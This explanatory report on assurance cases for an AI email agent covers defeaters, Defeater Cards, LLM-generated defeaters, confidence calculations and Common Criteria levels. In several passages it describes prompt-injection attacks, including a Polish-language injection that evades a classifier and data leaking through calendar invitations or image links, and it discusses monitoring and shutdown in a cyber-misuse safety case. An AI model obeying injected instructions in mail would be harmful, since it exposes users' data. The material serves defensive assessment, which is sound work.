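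Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the limit on minor doubts with a program that checks software automatically but leaves some questions for people to settle: "10 might be OK, but not 100." The same limit applies to the attempts that a person has to judge in the email test. Suppose 2% of these attempts are leaks that the person mistakes for harmless behaviour. With ten attempts, the chance of missing at least one leak is about 18%. With 100, it is about 87%, and the expected number of missed leaks is two. Two leaks among the 600 attempts would raise the upper limit on the leak rate that the test supports from 0.5% to about 1%, so judgements that are acceptable individually could together undermine the claim.

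Limiting the damage from an attack can change how we classify a doubt about it. A doubt about an attack that could expose the whole mailbox is probably significant. If the mailbox interface allows access to at most 20 messages per session, the same doubt may be minor.

More evidence can't resolve every significant doubt. RobotCorp lists the possibility that continued use of the agent will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The team rates this doubt as high severity and says that better evidence or arguments can't resolve it. Under the four classes, a significant doubt can't simply be left in place. The company could reduce the risk by restricting how employees use the agent, or it could limit its claim to a shorter period and check for changes before renewing it.

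### Where a known failure rate belongs

Suppose the company finds that 0.3% of injection attempts succeed and sees no way to lower that rate. It could claim that fewer than five in 1,000 attempts succeed, or it could claim that the agent does not leak and list the 0.3% as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby lend some support to the latter approach by including chance events among the sources of residual doubt. For example, engineers may design a system to survive the failure of one sensor because past experience suggests that this is enough, but more sensors could always fail. Leaving that possibility out makes the claim simpler.

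However, a known leak rate makes the absolute claim false. When assessors check the argument's logic, they ignore residual doubts because they assume the consequences are insignificant. At a success rate of 0.3%, 300 independent attempts have about a 59% chance of producing at least one leak. If the company treated the leak rate as a residual doubt, it would be telling its managers to ignore a leak that will probably happen within a month.

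The rate should therefore go in the claim, where testers can refute it and the owner can use it to estimate losses. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put such figures there. Listing a permanent failure among the doubts also makes the list less useful, because readers get used to an entry that nobody can close.

The list of doubts should cover reasons the rate might be wrong. Attackers may be more skilled than the testers, for example, or the leak counter may have missed some successes. The top claim in RobotCorp's case is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below one in 10,000. The team divides this probability between branches of the argument, for instance allowing one in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice. One of the case's defeaters is that nobody has derived the one-in-10,000 target or assessed confidence in it.

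An author can still leave a known chance failure among the doubts if it is negligible over the whole period and volume the claim covers. A random memory error that makes the gateway accept a forbidden address might qualify. A classifier's miss rate is almost never negligible, because an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets past the classifier.

### Defeater Cards

A list with one line per defeater rarely shows how someone found the problem or why the team dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form. The paper draws 16 criteria from a review of 46 papers on assurance cases and related documentation. The criteria cover where a defeater came from, whether an outsider can audit the process, why the defeater matters and where it applies, how well the response works, and how the discussion went. The card arranges this information under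 six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

The card below is for the Polish objection, with invented figures.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag and type | EM-14; language coverage; evidence validity |
| | Version, date and status | 2; 4 December 2026; open |
| What? | Affected node | "The classifier misses at most 10% of injections in incoming mail." |
| | Description | The classifier misses about three times as many injections in Polish as in English. |
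| | Source | A reviewer raised the doubt. Testers then translated 200 attacks. The classifier missed 62 in Polish and 19 in English. |
| Why? | Rationale | Earlier tests were all in English. Attackers can choose the language, so the small share of Polish mail gives no protection. |
| | Assumptions | Translated attacks work about as well as attacks by a Polish speaker. |
| | Severity | High: a miss rate of 31% against a limit of 10% |
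| Who? | Automated | A language model translated the attacks. |
| | Human | A security tester ran them. A Polish-speaking manager checked 50 translations. |
| When? | Trigger | An email contains instructions in Polish. |
| | Frequency | As often as attackers choose |
| | Phase | Testing before deployment; repeat after every classifier update |
| Where? | Component | Injection classifier |
| | Context | Email bodies. Nobody has tested Polish attachments or web pages. |
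| How? | Monitoring and mitigation | A language detector sends Polish mail to a person, and the agent never reads it. |
| | Reliability and validity | The detector caught 397 of 400 Polish test emails. |
| | Limitations | The detector considers only the main language of each email. |
| | Residual risks | A Polish instruction inside an English email still reaches the agent. |
| Comments | Notes | The product manager wanted to mark this as mitigated. The tester disagreed. |

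The tester is right. Anyone who can write an attack in Polish can put it inside an English email, so the remaining risk is significant. The company needs to test mixed-language emails, or find a defence that works on them, before it closes the card.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a small drone's collision-avoidance system and a molecular circuit made of DNA. They also published 12 more cards from seven systems. These examples show that people can use the form in different fields, but Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Nobody has yet measured whether the cards help reviewers find more problems, or whether teams would keep filling them in.

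The drone card shows how the extra detail gives a reviewer something to check, which a label such as "sensor disagreement" alone would not. According to its severity entry, evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights were delayed by more than 1.5 seconds, which violated a two-second limit. A delay of 1.6 seconds would not exceed that limit by itself, so a reviewer would want to know what the figure measures.

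A complete set of cards can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many easy objections and leaves out or misclassifies the serious ones. A company could fill in 50 cards on minor classifier errors without asking whether its testers were as capable as its attackers. The most obvious check is to have someone outside the team look for defeaters before seeing the cards.

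### Where to look

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and recommend giving other people the job of finding flaws, much as a court relies on a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. They suggest that a case team drawn from several professions first challenge its own argument. Experts elsewhere in the organisation then challenge it, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round.

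In its own sessions, the team can run a pre-mortem, in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely cause was. Checklists can also help. One item on the checklist from Barrett and colleagues is whether a key term means the same thing throughout the argument. *Secure* could easily mean "sends no email to strangers" in one part of the email agent's case and "leaks nothing" in another. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which is based on published safety cases, offers another starting point, though it too has had no user study.

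Outsiders can find problems that the team has stopped seeing. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found it vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers discovered this partly because they weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. But reviewers have their own biases, which may not exactly offset the developers'. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work may also be lenient.

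Red teams, who attack the agent as an adversary would, find defeaters by experiment. A single successful attack may do little to refute a rate claim, but it can refute another claim in the case. If the data left through a calendar invitation, the sideclaim about how data can leave is false, however rare the leak. The company should therefore count each successful attack and also examine how it worked.

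Incident reports can provide defeaters that have already caused harm. If another company's agent leaked data through an image link, the email team can ask whether its own agent loads images. Reports cover only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that a problem doesn't exist. Gohar and colleagues want each card to state its source partly so that readers can tell observed problems from hypothetical ones.

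RobotCorp's team also looked for defeaters by examining the simplifications in its argument. It tested four, including the assumption that an AI's ability to act covertly resembles a person's. Three lacked enough support and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The team then compared the case with guidance on malicious employees from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The comparison showed that the case did not cover whether the agent might influence staff. It also did not cover the possibility that the agent might help an outsider gain access, which the team had left to a separate case. A security team could compare the email agent with a new temporary worker in the same way.

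### Asking a language model

Language models can produce possible defeaters quickly. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most of this work builds on eliminative argumentation. In one of two evaluations that Viger reports, reviewers assessed 171 model-written defeaters for an adaptive cruise control and the CERN machine protection system. They checked whether each defeater gave concrete information on what the problem was, where it applied and why it mattered. About 52% did so on all three points. About 5% were hallucinations that nobody could repair, such as completely irrelevant objections.

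In the other evaluation, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters in the study came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so the two together found more than either did alone. The practitioners found the suggestions easy to review and especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

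Viger argues that a hallucinated defeater is relatively safe because it creates false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of a single objection, but a long list of refuted objections can make a search look thorough when the model has missed the main problem. The 5% figure does not measure what the model missed. The risk may be greater if the company uses the same model to run the agent and to criticise its case, because the agent and the critic may share blind spots.

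Judging the quality of a defeater is also hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two experts' ratings from the same study. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. For the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, the experts agreed on 42 of 75, slightly fewer than chance would predict. This is partly because both gave most of the reasons the top mark, which makes chance agreement high. Still, a company that relies on one expert to filter the model's suggestions may get a different list with another.

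Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no errors. But the training examples were the defeaters the two experts agreed on, so the score is weak evidence of how well it rates the disputed ones. The program rates how well written a defeater is, but only an investigation can establish whether it is true.

These results come from studies of conventional systems, using models that are now more than 18 months old. Current models may well do better, but the company should test that on its own case, for example by checking whether a model finds defeaters that reviewers have already confirmed. For now, it makes sense to have people search first, then use a model to look for defeaters they missed, and have at least two people judge its suggestions.

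### Keeping rejected defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a company keep a defeater it has refuted, together with the argument against it, because later developers and assessors are likely to have the same doubt. They can then check the recorded answer instead of starting again, which is especially useful when the people who investigated the doubt have left.

A refutation may also become invalid. The objection about calendar invitations fails only while the agent's credentials don't let it create them. If someone later gives the agent a scheduling tool, the objection becomes valid. The record should therefore name the facts each refutation depends on, so that the company can search for them when it changes the agent.

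The record also lets an auditor see whether the team rejected objections for good reasons. RobotCorp's team originally assumed that human oversight would work as well on AI agents as it does on people. The team withdrew this assumption because it lacked evidence and because AI agents differ from people in speed and how much they produce. It left the assumption in the case, marked as withdrawn, as an audit trail. Without that entry, a new team member might reintroduce it.

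Some people think that assessors should judge the finished argument independently of its developers, without seeing the defeaters. Bloomfield and others quote their colleague Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Clarissa/ASCE can hide or show the defeaters to suit either view. A company could hide them until the assessors have searched independently and written their own list. It could then look for serious objections that only the assessors had listed, to learn where its own search had failed.

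## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

Reviewers who have no remaining objections to an assurance case may still be more confident in some parts than in others. They may be almost certain that the email agent's gateway rejects unapproved recipients, but only fairly confident that the agent has no other way to send data out. The owner who has to approve the agent wants to know how confident to be in the top claim, given these judgements. To work this out, assessors assign a probability to each piece of evidence and each assumption, calculate a probability for the claim they support, and repeat the process up the argument until they have a probability for the top claim.

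People disagree about whether it is wise to put a number on confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite one disaster that supports doing so and another that counts against it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure, and a number would have been clearer. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown.

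### Why the numbers come last

Assessors who follow Assurance 2.0 leave this calculation until last, because it can't reveal a missing step. An author who forgot the email agent's browser could be 99% confident in each of the two subclaims about the gateway, and multiplying those figures would still give 98%.

The logical check is limited too, because it gives only a yes or no result. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, developers could test a system less thoroughly and still have a sound argument, but that argument would deserve less confidence. A graded measure helps an owner decide whether more evidence is worth its cost, especially for less critical systems, where cheaper evidence may be enough.

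Assessors can leave residual doubts out of the calculation, or they can treat the claim that a doubt will not matter as another assumption and estimate its probability.

### From evidence to the first claim

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging code that developers disabled but left in. Such code is hazardous because a fault could make it run. The evidence is a set of tests that exercised the program to a specified degree.

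Assessors need three estimates. They might be 80% confident that the tests achieved the specified coverage, and 95% confident in the inference from that coverage to the absence of unreachable code. They might also be 90% confident in the sideclaim that the engineers measured coverage on the code that runs, not the source code it came from. Multiplying the three gives 68.4%. Each estimate is fairly high, but few owners would approve a critical system at 68% confidence.

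### Six results from the same three numbers

Higher in the argument, a claim usually has several subclaims, and the right rule for calculating confidence in it depends on how they relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules using three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and therefore doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
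|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product: 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Conditional chain: 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a different set of cases | Average, if the cases have equal weight | 0.85 |
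| Each supports the same claim, but they may overlap completely | Best single strand | At least 0.9 |
| Each supports the same claim independently | Product of doubts: 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

A claim that needs all three subclaims loses its support if any of them is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the three doubts, 45%, so confidence is at least 55% however the subclaims are related. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is the product of their probabilities, 61.2%. If they tend to be true together, the probability is higher, but it can't exceed 80%, the probability of the least certain subclaim.

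The email agent's original claim is of this kind because it needs both gateway subclaims and the sideclaim to be true. The sum of doubts is the safe choice if one engineer configured both the gateway and the agent's tools, since a single misunderstanding could affect all three claims.

The conditional chain is for steps that happen in order. To contain a leak, for example, staff must notice it, then find the cause, then switch off the agent. Assessors estimate their confidence in each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidence in the second subclaim rises from 85% to 89% if the first is true, and confidence in the third rises from 80% to 95% if both of the others are. Multiplying these two conditional figures by the 90% confidence in the first subclaim gives 76.1%.

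Separate strands of evidence for the same claim have the opposite effect, because one strand can remove doubts that another leaves. Suppose three strands would leave 10%, 15% and 20% doubt on their own. If they are independent, together they leave only 0.3% (10% × 15% × 20%). But if the strongest strand already removes every doubt that the other two would, those two add nothing and confidence stays at 90%.

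An author can also divide a claim into cases, such as different operating conditions. If exactly one of three equally likely cases will arise, confidence that the system will cope is the average of the confidence in each case, 85%. If the cases have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is the weighted average, 86.5%.

The average can mislead in a security argument because it is the probability that the agent copes with whichever case arises. If the claim is that the agent copes with all three cases, every subclaim must be true, and the argument can't support more than 80% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the average for arguments divided by hazard or by component, but a claim that a system is safe often requires every hazard to be under control and every component to work. An attacker also changes the weights. If the cases are email bodies, attachments and calendar invitations,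 the attacker will use whichever the agent handles worst, so the lowest figure matters most.

The same three inputs can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%, and an author who wants a high number can get one by presenting three necessary conditions as three strands of evidence. Reviewers should establish how the subclaims relate before they look at the arithmetic. They can test this by imagining that one subclaim is false. If the others would then give no reason to believe the claim they are meant to support, they are not separate strands.

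### Why larger arguments score lower

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, used only the product of confidences and the sum of doubts, and showed how quickly confidence falls under each. If every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and assessors are 99% confident in each item at the bottom, the product is 96% after one level, 85% after two, just over 50% after three and less than 8% after four. Under the sum of doubts, confidence is zero after four levels.

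This seems to penalise thoroughness, since a more detailed argument has more items to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that smaller steps are often easier to justify. For example, standards for the most critical aircraft software require developers to check the code against detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against the general ones, instead of checking the code directly against the general ones. This adds evidence to the argument, but assessors can be much more confident in each smaller step than in the single large one.

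They also ask how aircraft can be so safe when such calculations give so little confidence in their safety. Part of their answer is that aircraft have redundant systems and controllers that correct small errors many times a second, which the generic rules ignore. That explanation doesn't apply to an agent, because its controller can't recall an email that has already been sent.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use. The newer rules give higher figures where an argument contains separate strands or cases, but not for a claim that needs all 256 items to be true. For such a claim, the author has to find stronger evidence or an argument with fewer necessary conditions.

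### When a second strand seems to lower confidence

Returning to the unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that assessors are 95% confident in the claim from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Adding the two would count the overlap twice, so the combined confidence is

95% + 90% − overlap

If the strands are independent, the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the result is 99.5%. Multiplying the doubts gives the same answer, since 5% of 10% is 0.5%.

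The step also has a sideclaim that the two strands are sufficiently diverse and independent. If the assessors are 90% confident in this sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

This is below the 95% from testing alone and slightly below the 90% from static analysis alone. An assessor who follows the rule would seem to become less confident after receiving more good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but that doesn't explain why adding the second strand should lower confidence.

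The cause is the final multiplication, which gives the claim no credit if the sideclaim is false. If the strands turn out not to be independent, the tests still support the claim, and the assessors should still be at least 95% confident in it. Allowing for both possibilities gives a better estimate:

0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%

Multiplication is right when a false sideclaim would destroy all the support. If the engineers tested and analysed an old version of the program, neither result is much evidence about the new one. An author should therefore separate the two conditions. If the author is 98% confident that the engineers used the right version, the estimate becomes 0.98 × 99.05%, or about 97%.

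Even the 99.5% depends on how confident the assessors were before they saw any evidence. If they started at 50% and the two results are independent, Bayes' theorem gives 99.4%, almost the same. But if they started at 90%, a static analysis that leaves them at 90% has not added to their confidence, and the two results together justify only 95%. This is another reason to check how much each result changed the assessors' confidence, as Good's measure does, before combining them.

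An assessor who has made that check and confirmed the version could report:

> We are at least 95% confident from testing alone. If the static analysis is independent of the tests, which we think is 90% likely, we are 99.5% confident.

This is more useful than 89.5% or 99.5% alone, because the owner can see what the decision depends on. The independence of the strands doesn't matter if 95% is enough, but it is the first thing to investigate if the owner needs 99%.

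### A case about cyber misuse

Barrett and colleagues applied the older rules to part of a published template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that, if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take its AI system offline within seven days. The three subclaims are that monitoring detects every new attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within the next five days, and that the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

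Some of the probabilities in such a case are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would switch off a product at their company's expense. The Delphi method is a common way to get forecasts from experts, who give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human panel, so they used 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

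As a test, the panel first answered 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was true. It gave 69% to the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 67% to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down.

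When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the standard deviations of the results were only four to seven points. The method is therefore repeatable, but its estimates could still be wrong, because all 50 experts were the same model and could easily share a mistake.

The inputs to the confidence calculation did not come from the panel. Barrett and colleagues chose them for illustration:

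| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Updated safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about 22%. Barrett and colleagues also included a sideclaim, held with 80% confidence, for the step that joins the three, which lowers the result to 17%. The sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

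Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked this example and concluded that the product is exact, because each step depends on the one before it and the estimates already allow for that. But the product gives only the probability of meeting all three deadlines, and the developer could miss one and still finish within seven days. If detection took two days, the update two and the shutdown one, the system would be offline after five days. The 22% is therefore a lower bound on confidence that the developer would finish within seven days, and a better argument would estimate the total time directly.

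Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If the seven estimates in this small part of the case were all equal, each would have to be about 99.3% to reach it. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for forecasts about new technology and human behaviour. The complete case would need even higher figures.

They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that these calculations are better for comparisons and "what if" questions than for setting an absolute level of confidence. For example, they suppose that refuting the objection about undetected attacks would raise confidence in the evidence for detection from 60% to 85%, which would raise the result for the whole fragment from 17% to 25%. If refuting the objection about pressure to stay online raised the corresponding figure from 80% to 90%, the result would rise only to 20%. On these assumptions,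 the team should investigate undetected attacks first, and that ranking could be right even if the 17% is badly wrong.

Barrett and colleagues found that estimating the probabilities can also improve the case by making people examine each part of it. They suggest that the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them.

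### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where each variable's probability depends on those that feed into it. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one uses weighted averages.

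A Bayesian network can represent relationships that the simple rules leave out. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the user specifies whether a claim needs all its subclaims or only one. When it needs them all, the user supplies a "leakage", the probability that the claim is false even if every subclaim is true. The user also gives each subclaim a "link weight", which sets how much belief in the claim falls if that subclaim alone is false.

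With no leakage and link weights of 1, this method gives the ordinary product, which is 61.2% for the three subclaims in the earlier example. With link weights of 0.5, it gives about 79% if the subclaims are independent. Being able to adjust the weights is useful only if someone can justify the values chosen.

Dempster–Shafer theory and its relatives distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, either of which may leave an assessor 50% confident. Subjective logic, which *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses, does this by recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. Belief and disbelief might each be 0.5 when strong evidence points both ways, while uncertainty would be 1 when there is no evidence.

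Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve methods. Only two methods came with any empirical assessment. For most of the others, the support was a worked example with a plausible answer, which can't show that a method will be reliable elsewhere.

One of the counterexamples concerns a Bayesian method by Zhao and colleagues. The claim is that a system is safe because its engineers have identified and eliminated hazards A and B. The argument also depends on the list of hazards being complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gives 89.46% confidence that the system is safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% only increases the result to 89.996%. Lowering confidence in the list to 0.01%, which means the assessor is nearly certain it is incomplete,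 still gives 86.4%. A manager who saw only that last figure would not know that the hazard analysis was worthless.

### How far the reply succeeds

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures occur because the methods use the same calculation to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards before doing any calculation. The new rules also give better results. If confidence in the combined subclaims is 90%, they give an overall confidence of 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

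This handles the hazard-list example well. The result now depends on the weak part of the argument, and any error is on the side of caution, since a system with an incomplete list of hazards may still be safe. But the same multiplication causes the odd result for testing and static analysis, so authors need to consider what would follow if a sideclaim were false before applying it.

The reply works less well against another of Graydon and Holloway's objections, that averaging can hide one weak subclaim among many strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would never accept a subclaim with very low confidence as true. But they might accept one at 70%. If the other 19 subclaims are at 99%, the average is about 97.6%, while an argument that depends on all 20 can't justify more than 70% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the probabilities helps reviewers notice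 such weak points, but this only works if reviewers look at each subclaim's probability and not just the overall figure.

A similar objection is that an author can change an average by dividing the argument differently. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller subclaim would normally be lower. A more direct remedy is to keep the weights fixed. If the ten new subclaims share the original's half of the weight, the average stays at 72.5%. Reviewers should therefore ask for the weights and the reasons for them.

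Checking the logic first also requires people to decide when a subclaim is well enough supported to count as true, which is a hard judgement. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for the weight of evidence, presumably because the right one depends on the system. Two careful teams could set different thresholds and disagree about whether a case is ready for any calculation.

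Graydon and Holloway's main objection was that such numbers lacked validation. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used the numbers to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids known counterexamples, but they offer no study in which assessors who used it made better decisions. Until such a study exists, the rules are best used to find weak points in an argument, not to decide whether it is acceptable.

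### Reporting confidence to the person who decides

Assessors should give each estimate as a range and carry both ends through the calculation. For the email agent's original claim, the ranges might be:

| Part of the argument | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message goes through the gateway | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| The gateway rejects every unapproved recipient | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| The agent has no other way out | 80% | 88% | 95% |

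Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 72% confidence at the low end, and multiplying the confidence values gives 93% at the high end. This range represents what the assessors know more fairly than the 84% from multiplying the middle values, though it is less impressive.

The assessors should then change one estimate at a time to see which matters most. Moving the first from its middle to its high value raises the product from 83.7% to 84.5%. The same change to the second raises it to 85.4%, and to the third, 90.3%. The company should therefore spend its next week of work checking the agent's tools and permissions rather than running more gateway tests. The assessors should also try a different rule for combining the estimates, such as adding the doubts instead of taking the product, because a wrong assumption about independence can matter more than a wrong input.

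The record should include who made each estimate, their evidence and any adjustments they made by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that confidence in the same evidence may vary greatly between assessors. It helps if assessors write down their estimates before discussing them. If one says 95% and another says 60%, the average of 77.5% represents neither view, and the reason they disagree may be a defeater that no one has recorded. Recording names also lets the company check later whose estimates were accurate.

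Whether a given level of confidence is enough depends on what happens if the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

*R* = *P*ₒₖ × *R*ₒₖ + (1 − *P*ₒₖ) × *R*ₙₒₜ ₒₖ

Here *P*ₒₖ is confidence in the argument, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if the argument is right, and *R*ₙₒₜ ₒₖ is the risk without it. For the payments agent described earlier, the expected monthly loss is at most £2,500 if the rate claim is true, and the caps limit it to £300,000 if the claim is badly wrong. The expected loss is therefore at most £32,250 at 90% confidence and £5,475 at 99%. Halving the caps would halve both figures, and may be easier than gaining another nine percentage points of confidence.

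The headline figure should always appear with its assumptions. For the email agent, the summary could say that confidence is between 72% and 93%, that the upper figure assumes the three parts are independent, and that the weakest part is the list of ways out. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing the figure beside ratings of the evidence, the reasoning and how far experts agree. They also recommend stating the chance that a risk will happen rather than the chance that it won't, because positive wording can encourage people to accept more risk. An owner who reads "there may be a 28% chance that this claim is false" is likely to ask better questions than one who reads "we are at least 72% confident".

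## How Common Criteria grades a security evaluation

An owner who doesn't trust the assessors' percentages can ask how thoroughly an independent evaluator has examined the agent. Governments and industry have graded security products this way for decades under Common Criteria, an international standard that covers firewalls, smart cards, operating systems and similar products. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the current edition, CC:2022, as ISO/IEC 15408. The companion manual for evaluators is Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022).

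Most of these products are conventional, but some contain mechanisms that sometimes fail, such as PINs and fingerprint readers. The rules for those mechanisms are a good guide to how an evaluator would judge an agent that resists most prompt injections.

### From product to certificate

Suppose a vendor sells the email agent and wants it certified. The vendor first decides where the product's boundary lies. If the mail gateway is inside it, the laboratory examines the gateway. Otherwise, the laboratory assumes that every customer has a suitable one, and the certificate does not cover whether they do.

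The vendor then writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it must provide. Most functions come from a standard catalogue, which includes access control and control over where information may flow. A vendor who can't express a function in the catalogue's terms may define a new one. The new function must be measurable, unlike "the agent resists manipulation", so that evaluators can show whether the product conforms.

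The security target also lists assurance components, each of which specifies evidence the vendor must supply and what the evaluators do with it. For example, one component requires a description of the design and another requires independent testing. CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, explains in its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) that these requirements normally cover the whole product, regardless of how much control the vendor has over each part. A vendor who rents the agent's language model might therefore need design documents from the model's supplier.

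The laboratory checks the security target and then the product. Its evaluators install the agent, confirm that its configuration matches the security target, and test it. They also search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. They must describe each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. This is harder for an agent than for a firewall, because the same injection may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The evaluators would have to repeat each attack many times and compare success rates.

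Finally, the laboratory reports to a certification body, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. Countries in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates under agreed conditions.

### The seven levels

Common Criteria has seven ready-made packages of assurance components, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), because most buyers would find it hard to compare products if vendors chose every component separately. The names and uses below come from CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022), with the December 2023 correction to the name of EAL5.

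| Level | Name | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The threats are not serious, but the buyer wants some independent check. |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The buyer wants low to moderate assurance, perhaps for an older system with incomplete development records. |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The buyer wants moderate assurance without substantial re-engineering. |
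| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The buyer wants moderate to high assurance in an ordinary commercial product. |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The developer plans for high assurance from the start. |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The product protects valuable assets against significant risks. |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The risk is extremely high, and the security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis. |

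An EAL1 evaluation costs little, and the laboratory can do it without the developer's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level that is affordable for an existing product. A vendor can also add components to a level or replace some with stricter ones.

Three rows show most of what rises from one level to the next.

| | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
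| Design documents | Interfaces only | Basic design | Architectural design | Modular design | Semi-formal modular design | Complete semi-formal modular design | The same, with a formal high-level design |
| Independent testing | Evaluators' own tests | Own tests and a sample of the developer's | As EAL2 | As EAL2 | As EAL2 | As EAL2 | Own tests and all of the developer's |
| Attacker assumed in the vulnerability analysis | Basic | Basic | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | High | High |

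A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules and meanings, while a formal one uses a notation that also has rules of inference, so people can prove statements about the design. Independent testing hardly changes between EAL2 and EAL6, and most of the extra work goes into studying the design and searching it for weaknesses.

An agent would have serious difficulty meeting the requirements in the design row. If the language model performs a security function, such as disregarding injected instructions, the evaluators need a description of how it does so. Nobody can yet describe a large model's learned behaviour module by module, as a vendor can describe a gateway. An agent whose security depends on its model would therefore struggle to reach even the middle levels, even if it tested well.

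**The level measures how rigorously the product was examined, not how strong its protection is.** For example, one vendor's gateway might only log outgoing mail and pass at EAL5, while another's blocks unapproved recipients and passes at EAL2. The first gateway has the higher level but would not stop any leaks. A buyer has to read the security target to find out what the product is supposed to do.

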